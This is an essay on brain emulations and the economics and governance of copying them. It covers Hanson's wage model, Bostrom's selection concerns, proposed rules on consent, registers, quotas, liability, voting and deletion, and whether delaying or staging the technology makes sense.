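# Delaying or staging the arrival of brain emulations until copying can be governed

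## Brain emulation and what cheap copying would do to wages

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Neuroscientists have models that cover every neuron in a fruit fly's brain and match a few of the fly's behaviours. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first human-scale emulation could arrive by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years after that.

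Brain emulation is a political subject because software costs little to copy. Raising and educating a human lawyer takes some 25 years, but copying an emulated lawyer would take only as long as transferring the file, and the copy would start work with everything the original had learned. Some writers therefore propose slowing the technology, confining the first emulations to a few licensed projects, or letting emulated labour into the economy in steps, so that rules on copying are in place before there are millions of copies. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that delay would make the change more sudden and less equal. Much of the case for delay nevertheless starts from the same essay's account of what copying would do to wages.

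### What an emulation is and what it needs

A brain emulation is usually defined as a software model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain, that behaves in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. The definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The term comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run programs written for an old one. In an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared designing an artificial intelligence to studying what an old program does and writing a new version for a new computer. He compared emulating a brain to writing an emulator, which lets the programmer run the old code without understanding it.

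An emulation needs a scan, a set of neuron models and a computer. The scan records which cells connect, through which synapses and how strongly. Current methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image each section and trace the cells from one image to the next.

A scan alone is a still picture. To run it, programmers need neuron models, the rules for how each kind of cell or synapse responds to a signal and changes afterwards. Researchers fit these rules largely by recording living cells and adjusting the equations until the model matches the cell, which is why *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts recording brain activity as a core capability alongside mapping and modelling. The computer then has to apply the rules to about 86 billion neurons. Schons estimates that this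 would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI), even with the simplest possible neuron models.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without a theory of how it produces thought, using only a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If they are right, engineers could copy a working emulation long before they understood it well enough to redesign it. Much of Hanson's economics depends on that gap between copying and redesign.

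A language model trained on someone's writing is not an emulation of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which can imitate the style and opinions found in the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

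Schons expects the first human-scale emulations to be generic, because they will draw on data from many brains, and to have nobody's memories. They would not meet the definition above, but once trained for a job, they could affect wages in much the same way.

### How copying sets the wage

Hanson begins with a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with her skills and little else. Hanson supposes that she will agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether the copy can earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even start with a loan for its hardware and repay it from wages, and its life would still seem worth living.

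After the first copy, each new one lowers the wage a little but changes nothing else in this calculation, so she keeps agreeing to more copies until the wage reaches her minimum. Even if most people found copying repellent and refused, the wage would still fall, because a handful of willing lawyers could supply as many copies as clients would pay for. Hanson expects that a large fraction of lawyers would end up being copies of one person. His argument requires only that there be too many willing lawyers for them to collude to keep pay high.

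Some invented numbers show where the copying stops. Suppose 100,000 human lawyers earn $100 an hour each, so that clients together spend $10 million an hour on legal work, and suppose this total stays the same however many lawyers share it. An emulation does the same work as a human, at a running cost (the price of the computing, memory and power that keep it going) of $10 an hour. Then:

wage = $10,000,000 ÷ (100,000 + number of copies)

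The first copy earns almost $100 and costs $10, so making it is profitable. The same is true of a great many copies after it.

| Copies at work | Hourly wage | Wage minus running cost | Humans' combined pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $90 | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $50 | $40 | $5 million |
| 400,000 | $20 | $10 | $2 million |
| 900,000 | $10 | $0 | $1 million |

Copying stops at 900,000 copies. A million workers then share $10 million an hour, so each earns $10, and another copy would cost more to run than it earned. The human lawyers have lost nine-tenths of their pay. Together the copies earn $9 million an hour and spend all of it on running costs. Clients get ten times as much legal work for the same money.

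Two of the example's assumptions affect the number of copies but not the final wage. The first is that all 100,000 humans keep working for $10 an hour. If they all quit, another 100,000 copies would replace them and the wage would still be $10. The second is that the total wage bill is fixed. If halving the wage instead led clients to buy four times the hours, there would be 9.9 million copies by the time pay reached $10. In a footnote, Hanson makes the looser assumption that output is roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. Labour then receives a constant share of income, so the wage bill grows whenever the economy does.

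Competition matters more. If one family of copies controlled the whole emulated supply and acted as a single seller, it would profit most by stopping at about 216,000, where the wage is near $32, and keeping the difference. A rival lawyer willing to copy herself and work for less would undercut that wage.

The $10 is the least realistic of these numbers. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the 20,000 GPUs that Schons mentions would cost $40,000 an hour, or 400 times the human lawyer's wage, and nobody would make a copy for profit. Copying would start to lower wages only when running a copy costs less than paying a human.

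Another assumption is that an emulation can do whatever a human worker can. Machines have so far raised most people's wages, because doing one task cheaply makes the tasks around it more valuable. Hanson's example, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, is the car, which ruined saddle makers and enriched machinists and designers. Wages rise this way only while machines cannot do some of the surrounding tasks. Emulations would have roughly human abilities in all areas and would take over a wide range of work at nearly the same time, perhaps leaving only the jobs where rich customers insist on a real person. The change would still take time. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson thinks janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, and new workers of any kind need time to learn a job from the people already doing it.

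Hanson also assumed that AI designed from scratch would still be far from human ability when emulations arrived. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he estimated that such AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level at the rate of progress he saw, but AI has since advanced faster than that. If other software already does the lawyer's work for less than $10 an hour, emulated lawyers put no further pressure on her pay.

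The interview gives a fuller formula, in which wages settle at the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever premium it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. With many copies, the training cost per copy becomes very small. If producing one superb lawyer costs $90 million, that comes to $100 for each of 900,000 copies. In *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation), Hanson (2016) estimates that once about 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will have fallen to within a factor of four of hardware and utility costs. Nobody can check this estimate yet. It is based on standard theory about competitive markets and assumes little regulation.

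### Which people end up as the copies

Cheap copying would also change what the typical worker is like. Suppose the example includes two equally skilled emulated lawyers, Ann and Beth. Ann agrees to be copied at any wage that covers the cost of running a copy, while Beth wants at least $30 an hour. Both are copied until the wage falls to $30, at about 233,000 copies. After that, only Ann is copied further, and if Beth's copies stop work when pay drops below their minimum, Ann's copies fill all 900,000 places. The typical lawyer is then far more content with hard work and low pay, even though neither Ann nor Beth has changed her mind.

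Hanson thinks this natural selection would be fast. Among ordinary humans, values pass unreliably from parent to child and a generation takes decades, so the world changes before selection can do much. Copies would inherit the original's values almost intact, and their numbers could grow as quickly as factories could make hardware. Lenders would speed up selection, since capable people with extreme and pliable values would be the best credit risks. Attitudes to death would also shift, because someone who regards the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will take profitable gambles that other people refuse. Hanson expects lineages that invested well to win out in the long run over those that copied themselves merely for pleasure, so he does not think selection would favour poverty for its own sake.

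In a 2016 review at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued against Hanson that employers who copy only a tiny hand-picked sample of humanity would pick humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Caplan thinks this undermines much of the detail in *The Age of Em*, which often reasons from how people in general behave. He also doubts that the copies would live well. Hanson holds that emulations could be poor without hunger, sickness or pain, and that employers in advanced industries rarely find pain useful. Caplan replies that employers today avoid using pain because free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. He seems right about this, which means that how bad a copy's life would be depends at least as much on whether it may leave as on its wage.

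### Bostrom's worry and Hanson's answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought selection might eliminate more than leisure. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he begins by observing that average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Emulations could double their numbers in days or less, faster than any economy grows. A state that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income and let all of them copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long, because even expansion at the speed of light would add resources far more slowly than unchecked copying would add claimants.

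He describes two places where such competition could lead. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers prevail by giving up humour, love, games, art and friendship for constant drudgery, because nothing else pays. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to split emulated minds into modules and to rent arithmetic, language or even decision-making from specialists. Those who keep a whole human mind lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits.

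Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution tends towards things worth having, though he does not claim that either outcome will happen. But he concludes that if competition does lead to one of them, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could change its course. A country that restrained its own emulations would fall behind countries that did not.

In a blog post, *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson responds to people who recoil from an emulated future. He says that foragers despised the life of farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. He argues that before disowning descendants who live by other values, people should look closely at how those descendants experience their own lives, especially if the new era would contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living. He allows that someone might do this and still reject that future,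 and says he could not confidently call that person wrong.

Hanson also argues that although wealth per copy may fall, the people who copy themselves choose that, much as parents choose children over a richer life without them. Meanwhile total wealth, including land and shares, rises. A human lawyer who owned part of the firms that lend to emulations could stop working and grow richer, but one whose only asset was her training would be ruined unless she had insurance or the state taxed copies and paid her the proceeds. Hanson concedes that governments often fail to make such deals. Human owners would also have to keep their property. Emulations could run so fast that, by Caplan's calculation at Econlib, a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each emulated generation would come to around 40% in each human year.

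This answers Bostrom's worry about drudgery better than his worry about mindlessness. Hanson counts lives that their owners find worth living, and a world of unconscious modules would contain none. The two men are also partly describing different periods. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy brains but cannot usefully rearrange them. He wrote in 1994 that once they could merge minds or split off parts, the era he was describing would be over and forecasting would get much harder. Bostrom's outsourcers appear at about that point. Both could be right, in which case the institutions people set up while emulations were still recognisably human would have to cope with what came next.

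### Delay, licensed projects and staged release

The lawyers' example depends entirely on unrestricted copying. Copying rules are the laws and institutions that would restrict it by determining who may copy an emulation, how many copies may run, and what each copy owes and is owed. The emulation transition is the period from the first working human emulation to an economy in which emulations do much of the work. The proposals stem from a fear that this transition might be over before legislators had agreed on any copying rules.

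Delay means holding back the research or the first human emulation, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met, such as a treaty taking effect. In the example, a delay keeps the wage at $100 for as long as it lasts.

Under a licensing system, development of the technology continues, but only a few organizations may make and run emulations, and inspectors monitor those organizations. An emulated lawyer could not borrow money to copy herself on rented hardware.

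Staged release lets the number and permitted uses of working emulations grow in steps, each conditional on how the last one went. If the first step let 100,000 copies work as lawyers, it would halve lawyers' wages to $50. After seeing that result, regulators would have to decide whether to admit another 300,000 copies, which would lower wages to $20.

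## Rules on copying that would have to exist first

Before admitting another 300,000 emulated lawyers, a regulator would want to know who had agreed to the copying, how many copies were already running, and who would pay if one of them stole from a client. Anyone who proposes a delay "until copying can be governed" assumes that institutions will one day be able to answer these questions. An assessor checking whether they can would look for a written rule covering each common dispute, officials who can detect violations, and a remedy that arrives before the damage multiplies. A legislature can write rules in a few weeks, but detection and remedy are harder because a thief or a careless employer can make a thousand copies in the time it takes to transfer the files.

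Two papers by Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest what some of the rules might be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) propose testing any limit on digital minds by considering which limits people would accept for themselves if humans could multiply in the same way. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list many claims that they say they are not yet ready to endorse with confidence. Both papers cover all kinds of digital minds. Some digital minds may differ enough from humans to justify different treatment, but the 2020 paper does not apply that reasoning to emulations.

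### Consent to being copied

Suppose Ann, the emulated lawyer who agrees to copying at any wage that covers her running cost, signs a contract on Monday that lets a firm make 1,000 copies of her and then copy those copies. Copy number 612 starts work on Tuesday. She remembers signing, but she now has a loan for her hardware and no claim to Ann's home or husband, and she does not want the firm to copy her.

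If a contract signed before copying binds every copy, one person can commit an unlimited number of others who never had a chance to refuse. If each copy must consent afresh, a firm can ask 1,000 copies, find one who says yes, and fill its order with copies of her. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put a mind capable of informed consent to work without it, but they do not think consent is enough when one unusually compliant person can become "an enormous exploited underclass". They also want society to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. A consent rule would therefore need to be accompanied by minimum living conditions that no copy could sign away.

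A firm could also choose when to ask for consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The volunteers agreed to the scans, but none of them is Emma, so nobody agreed on her behalf. The company keeps resetting her to whichever saved state works best for the task. For paperwork, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. A firm that wanted a signature could likewise search for the saved state most likely to sign. As one safeguard for changes to a digital mind, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state observe the effects and veto the changes. Applied to copying, this would let the Ann saved on Monday see how copy number 612 lives and veto any further copies before the firm makes them.

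### A register of running copies

A register would record each running copy, who made it, who operates it and where. Short-lived copies would be hard to count. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes an employer who saves a worker's state when she is most alert, runs a copy for a task of under an hour, deletes it, and starts again from the saved state. A register that counted running copies once a day would miss thousands of these people daily. It would also undercount fast emulations, because one running 1,000 times faster than a human does as much work and has as much experience in a day as 1,000 copies at normal speed, but would appear as a single entry. Hours of experience would be a better unit than the number of copies.

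Operators who break the law will not register their copies, so somebody has to look for them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memory of the visit. Its code could be public so that anyone could check it. They concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Even with these safeguards, this is a far broader power of search than democracies now give their police, and some voters might reasonably prefer to tolerate a few illegal copies.

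### Limits on numbers

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would restrict reproduction, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota.

Bonds and quotas would affect the lawyers' market differently. If running a copy costs $10 an hour, a copy that never switches off costs $87,600 a year, so a ten-year bond would be $876,000. The bond would protect the copy from destitution but, unlike a quota, would not limit the number of copies. An investor with enough money could keep posting bonds, and wages would keep falling until they barely covered running costs and the cost of tying up the money.

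A quota of 100,000 copies would hold the wage at $50. Each permit would then be worth $40 for every hour its copy worked, and legislators would have to decide whether the copy, her creator or the state collected it. Someone who ran a copy without a permit would gain the same $40 an hour, and a tighter quota would increase that gain while protecting human wages better.

Unlimited copying would also make a universal basic income unsustainable, as Bostrom argued in 2004. Shulman and Bostrom add that dividing the money differently would not protect humans. Equal payments would have to shrink below what a human can live on, and payments based on how much each recipient benefits would go mostly to copies, because the money that keeps one human alive for a day might keep an emulation running for a year.

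### Debts and crimes

Hanson asked in 1994 which copies to punish for a crime that one of them commits. Suppose Ann makes a copy on Monday, steals from a client on Tuesday and makes another copy on Wednesday. Monday's copy has the same character but had no part in the theft, while Wednesday's copy remembers committing it.

Bostrom and Shulman observe that courts already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two copies may resemble each other more closely than one person resembles herself decades apart. They infer that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities. This is a good reason to hold Wednesday's copy liable, but if Ann made 1,000 copies on Wednesday, a court that applied the argument to all of them would imprison 1,001 people for one theft. If the court imprisoned only one, Ann and her copies could choose whoever minded prison least. Bostrom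 and Shulman think the law might have to penalize a group's goals or its creators when its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for those goals.

Debts are a little easier to handle. If Ann made 1,000 copies of herself and each inherited her whole mortgage, the bank would have 1,001 debtors for one house. If none inherited it, she could copy herself, delete the original and escape the debt. Requiring whoever orders a copy to buy insurance would at least provide money for creditors and victims without anyone having to decide which copy was really Ann.

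### Votes

If a mayoral candidate in a city of 900,000 voters copied herself a million times in the week before the election, and each copy had a vote, she would win. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. A candidate who made a million copies of herself would then share one vote with them, so she would gain no votes by copying. The drawback is that thirty years later, when the copies had different jobs and politics, each would still have only about a millionth of a vote.

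The same paper proposes that two beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. Vote-sharing seems to conflict with that principle. The later paper replies that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect, and that the law may limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. Most people would probably accept such a limit on human duplicates for next week's election, but far fewer would accept it for life. Legislators could let copies earn full votes over time, as immigrants do, but then a patient candidate would copy herself earlier. A fair voting rule therefore depends on an effective limit on the number of copies.

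### Ending a copy

Suppose a copy agrees at nine in the morning that her employer will delete her at five, but at four she asks to keep running. Deleting her would be no tragedy if she still thought it no worse than losing the memory of one day, but she evidently no longer does.

Philosophers could not settle the matter for a court. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. The employee's case is harder because the copies who outlive her will not remember her day, while the machine's successor remembers everything up to the destruction.

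If the law let a copy keep running after her task ended, somebody would have to pay the $10 an hour it costs to run her, and employers would stop making copies for short tasks. If it did not, it would permit killing a person who was asking to live. A possible compromise is to store her. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the full state of the most advanced AI systems when an instance ends, and think that about 0.1% of the running budget might be reasonable. For a copy who cost $80 to run for an eight-hour shift, that would be eight cents. How much storage is worth to her depends on whether anyone has a duty to start her again.

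### Theft of a saved brain state

Every stored state of an emulation can also be stolen. Hanson warned that someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than for any existing software, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than software is. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking.

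Suppose police raid a warehouse and free 10,000 stolen copies of Ann. The copies are victims of a serious crime, but the quota doesn't allow them to exist. Deleting them would kill the people the police came to rescue, while granting them all permits would give every firm short of permits a reason to arrange a theft. Lawmakers would also have to decide whom the thief had robbed. If a company spent $90 million training Ann, any of her copies could ruin it by selling herself cheaply to a competitor. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think the law might have to restrict a digital mind's freedom to sell the intellectual property it embodies, which for an emulated human would include her own knowledge and skills.

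### What existing law would reach

No law discussed here was written with emulations in mind. The closest thing to a global standard is the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it calls for free and informed consent to neurotechnology, strict safeguards for neural data, and a ban on pressuring people into using enhancements. Those principles would help the person being scanned much more than the resulting copy, and none of the principles in that summary covers how many copies may run.

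Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to protect neural data, which both define as information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. That definition would cover the recordings that researchers use to fit neuron models, but probably not a scan of chemically fixed tissue, because the scan records the structure of a brain that is no longer active.

American laws on AI personhood come closer to covering emulations, though they would mostly remove protection. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. Utah's law (AGORA, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024) forbids courts and other governmental bodies from recognizing legal personhood in "artificial intelligence"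 or "an inanimate object". It does not define artificial intelligence, and it defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. A lawyer for an emulation could plausibly argue that its intelligence is not artificial because nobody designed it, though she would probably lose.

A brain emulation would probably not count as a person under Tennessee law, because it is a software program. The law that FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, lists as Public Chapter 781 of April 2026 excludes machines, hardware, algorithms, AI and any "software program" from the meaning of "person". Legilist's *SB 837* shows that the original bill also defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, and that the Senate dropped this definition but kept the exclusion of software.

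A Tennessee court could therefore settle several of the hard cases quickly. The candidate's million copies could not vote. Number 612's refusal would have no legal force, the owner of the file could delete her at four or at five, and the raid on the warehouse would recover stolen property. The exclusion does not limit how many copies the owner may run. As AI Frontiers notes, these laws also leave open whether non-persons can run a corporation, so a family of copies might still hold property and sign contracts through one.

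### A date, a test or no ending

A delay can end on a set date, once someone certifies that a condition holds, or only when legislators repeal it. The choice matters because politicians often do nothing, which would let a delay with a set date expire but prolong the other two kinds.

A ban with a fixed end date is clear, but if the first human-scale emulation is at least two decades away, as Schons guesses, a ten-year ban passed in 2027 would expire before there was anything to ban. The ten years would have to be counted from a technical milestone, such as a mouse emulation that passes agreed tests of behaviour. Even then, the ban could expire before any rules on copying were in place.

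The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the personhood laws has a mechanism for scientific review or a sunset clause, which would make the law lapse unless legislators renewed it. It suggests either a ten-year sunset or a trigger that would require legislators to reconsider the law if a body such as the National Academies reported that the science had materially changed. The trigger is a useful model for a delay because it specifies who assesses the science, what they must find and what happens as a result. But it would force only a review, after which legislators could keep the ban.

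The article also describes how a restriction can discourage work that it doesn't prohibit. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its money to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96% and remained scarce for 24 years. An open-ended ban on emulation might likewise discourage the work on registers and inspection needed before the ban could safely end.

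Bradley and Saad argue that developers should delay systems like Emma "unless and until such ethical issues are resolved". This is clear enough as moral advice, but a law would also need to say who decides whether the issues are resolved, and by what test. Philosophers may never agree on some of them, such as whether deleting a copy wrongs it. Without a named assessor and a test, the decision would fall to whichever government was in power, which could declare the issues resolved early or delay emulations indefinitely, depending on whether it favoured them.

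A precise condition can also amount to a ban. Suppose the delay ends when every member of UNESCO has ratified a treaty on copying. If each of the 194 members had a 99% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be about 14%. A requirement that no illegal copy be running anywhere would be worse, because nobody could ever prove that it had been met, and no criminal law achieves complete compliance.

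Something between these extremes is possible, at least for the register. Assessors could hide 100 dummy programs, each using as much computing power as an emulation, in commercial data centres and require inspectors to find 95 of them within an hour. Legislators could argue about the numbers, but the result would be clear. No such test could show whether vote-sharing was tolerable or how copies would react to deletion. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that calling for government regulation of digital minds was premature given how little anyone knew, and warned against making too many permanent choices early.

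### Police who are themselves emulations

Shulman remarks in passing that enforcing rules on the emulation market "might be difficult without emulation police officers", and the rest of his paper explains why such officers would be useful. A government could copy one trusted officer until there was an inspector for every resident. It could replace each inspector after a short shift with a fresh copy from the same saved state, so that the force's loyalties never drifted. Rival countries could admit joint teams of each other's inspectors. Unlike human inspectors, the visitors could be reset regularly to erase what they had learned, and this, along with limiting them to short public messages, would keep them from carrying secrets home.

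This makes the condition circular. If nobody may make an emulation until a reliable inspectorate exists, and a reliable inspectorate consists of emulations, the delay never ends.

Human inspectors might be able to enforce the rules on copying at first. At Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs per emulation, 100 emulations would need two million GPUs, which would be hard to hide. But such copies would also be too expensive to threaten anyone's wages. As running costs fell, copies would become profitable and easy to hide at about the same time, so human inspectors would start to miss unauthorized copies around when the rules began to matter.

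The forgetful inspector that Bostrom and Shulman describe is a digital mind but need not be an emulation, so other software could do the job instead. The delay could then end once governments trusted an AI system with access to every private computer, though that is itself a demanding condition. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly supervise any autonomous AI security force, so that nobody can use it to stage a coup.

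Legislators could instead exempt a small emulated police force, so that the delay applied to mass copying but not to the first emulation. They would then need some of the copying rules before they had the police to enforce them. Shulman's officers stay reliable because someone deletes them after each shift, and a law that gave every copy a right to continue would forbid those deletions. He acknowledges that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

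Legislators would also face a circular problem with evidence. The rules on voting and on ending copies depend on how quickly copies' opinions diverge and how many copies would ask to keep running as their scheduled end approached. Nobody knows either, and the only way to find out is to run some copies and ask them. This is one argument for using the early steps of a staged release to test the rules.

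## The argument for waiting and the objections to each premise

In 2006 Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued by email about whether governments should slow an emulation transition. In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and Hanson objected on a mailing list for transhumanists, who want technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The journal Hughes edited published the emails, with closing statements from both men, as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

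Hughes recalled Hanson forecasting, in a talk at Oxford, that the economy would double every couple of weeks. If that started to happen, Hughes wrote, he would want "strong regulatory action to slow and temper the transition". He thought such rapid change would be dangerous and undemocratic. He also suggested labour laws for emulations, including a requirement that each spend at least 30% of its computing time on something other than paid work.

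Hanson replied that the only way to keep emulations' wages far above the cost of making them was to prevent most of them from existing. Hughes accepted this and compared it to laws that send children to school instead of factories, which also make children less profitable and so give parents less reason to have them. He thought only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good deed, and that preventing vast numbers of such lives must count against any policy for raising wages, though it need not be decisive. In the lawyers' example, a quota of 100,000 copies holds the wage at $50 and rules out another 800,000 copies, which Hanson would count as a loss and Hughes would not.

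Hanson and Hughes disagreed less about enforcement. Hanson imagined a man who needs 10,000 workers in a world where running an emulation costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. Hiring legally would cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly made 10,000 copies of himself, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. Inspectors would have to check every computer that could run emulations efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hanson concluded that the policy would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

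Hanson doubted that any regulator could hold wages above about ten times their unregulated level. Hughes expected cheap surveillance to help with enforcement. He said that drivers in Connecticut speed because police officers are expensive, and that once trackers in cars made enforcement cheap, voters could decide whether they really wanted the speed limit. He granted that democracies can also waste enormous sums on enforcement and lose liberties in the process.

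Neither man set out a complete argument for delay. Hughes came nearest when he said that nobody had solved the dilemmas of copying, "which may be another reason to phase them in cautiously". To get from there to a delay, someone would need four premises:

1. Emulated labour would be worth copying on a large scale.
2. Copying without rules does harm that is hard to undo, because the copies then have interests and power of their own.
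3. People would use the time gained to write the rules.
4. The benefit of having the rules first exceeds the cost of waiting for them.

### Whether anyone would copy emulations for their labour

Employers would have little reason to copy emulations if AI arrived first and did the same work for less. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, makes this case in detail. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Schons optimistically dates a human emulation to the late 2040s. Sandberg's median date for the technology is 2064, according to the AI safety FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

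Advanced AI would speed up neuroscience, but the memo estimates that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would probably take at least another year, because much of the work is physical. Neurons grown in a dish need 1 to 3 months to mature before researchers can use them to fit neuron models. Researchers would need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them, which would take 3 to 12 months. Scanning and emulating a mouse, then comparing the emulation with the living animal, would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4. The total is 7 to 20 months, though the memo allows that with luck and about $10 billion of equipment, it might take only 6.

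Making the human scan much faster would require many more microscopes. A one-year scan would need about 16,000, and a three-month scan about four times as many. The author also does not expect an AI to find a way to avoid slicing the brain, because the details that distinguish one person's brain from another's lie in synapses spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and no known method can read them all in a living brain.

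The emulation would be extremely expensive to run. The memo estimates that it would need 20,000 GPUs, the same number as Schons, and so would cost $40,000 an hour. Unlike Schons, it assumes more realistic neuron models and saves computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The memo estimates that such a machine could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour's work would cost at least $8,000, or 40 times the pay of a senior professional on $200 an hour. A current AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. The emulation would take several hours to write one, at about a million times the cost. All the AI chips projected in the memo for the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, while the lawyers' example needs 900,000.

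Cheaper chips would not close the cost gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. Engineers might instead train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The author cites an estimate that the brain's useful work needs about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation uses, and a saving that large would bring the price down to around $40 an hour. But it is unclear whether the compressed version would still act like the original person after several months. It would also keep many of the human brain's inefficiencies, which AI designers can leave out.

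The author wrote the memo with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that produced most of the appendices and their detailed arithmetic. Some of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, a document produced by an emulation would cost about 100,000 times as much as one produced by an AI.

Hanson expected the opposite order, with emulations arriving first. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he converted his estimate of about three centuries for AI designed from scratch into twenty doublings of the world economy. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an emulation economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Hanson called this a long era because fast emulations would experience at least ten centuries, though human legislators would experience only ten months. A reader has since commented that the post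 "has aged badly". That is fair about AI, but the calculation is still a good reason to set the rules before the transition begins.

Emulated labour might still be worth copying if governments had halted AI development and emulations were the only software with human abilities. The memo's author gives a 10% chance that emulations could help with AI safety and, if they could, a 10% chance that politics would permit such a halt. Governments that could enforce the halt would already be inspecting large computers, so they would have much of what they needed to enforce copying rules. Without a halt, some people would still want emulations of themselves to survive, or of a particular person whose judgement they trusted. That demand might justify rules on consent and theft, but it would not produce 900,000 emulated lawyers, and delaying emulations would not protect lawyers' wages from AI.

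### Whether later legislators could undo the harm

If copying did prove profitable, legislators who waited to see what happened could have few options. They can lift a ban on copying at any time, but they can undo copying only by deleting or storing people who may want to keep running. Given enough hardware, 1,000 copies that doubled every month would become about a million after 10 months and a billion after 20. The copies could therefore outnumber the electorate before a parliament passed a quota, even if it started drafting one when there were only 1,000.

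The copies would probably oppose the quota as well. In a comment published with the debate, the novelist David Brin predicted that copies would consider it moral to multiply and immoral for the owners of the computers to stop them. This seems likely, because the most numerous copies would descend from people who had no objection to copying. They could defeat the quota if they had votes, and even without votes they would be doing much of the economy's work, possibly including maintaining the computers and enforcing the law.

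Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who also commented on the debate, shared Hanson's fear that copies would be enslaved and expected them to need both laws and security technology for protection. A later law could free enslaved copies but not undo what had happened to them.

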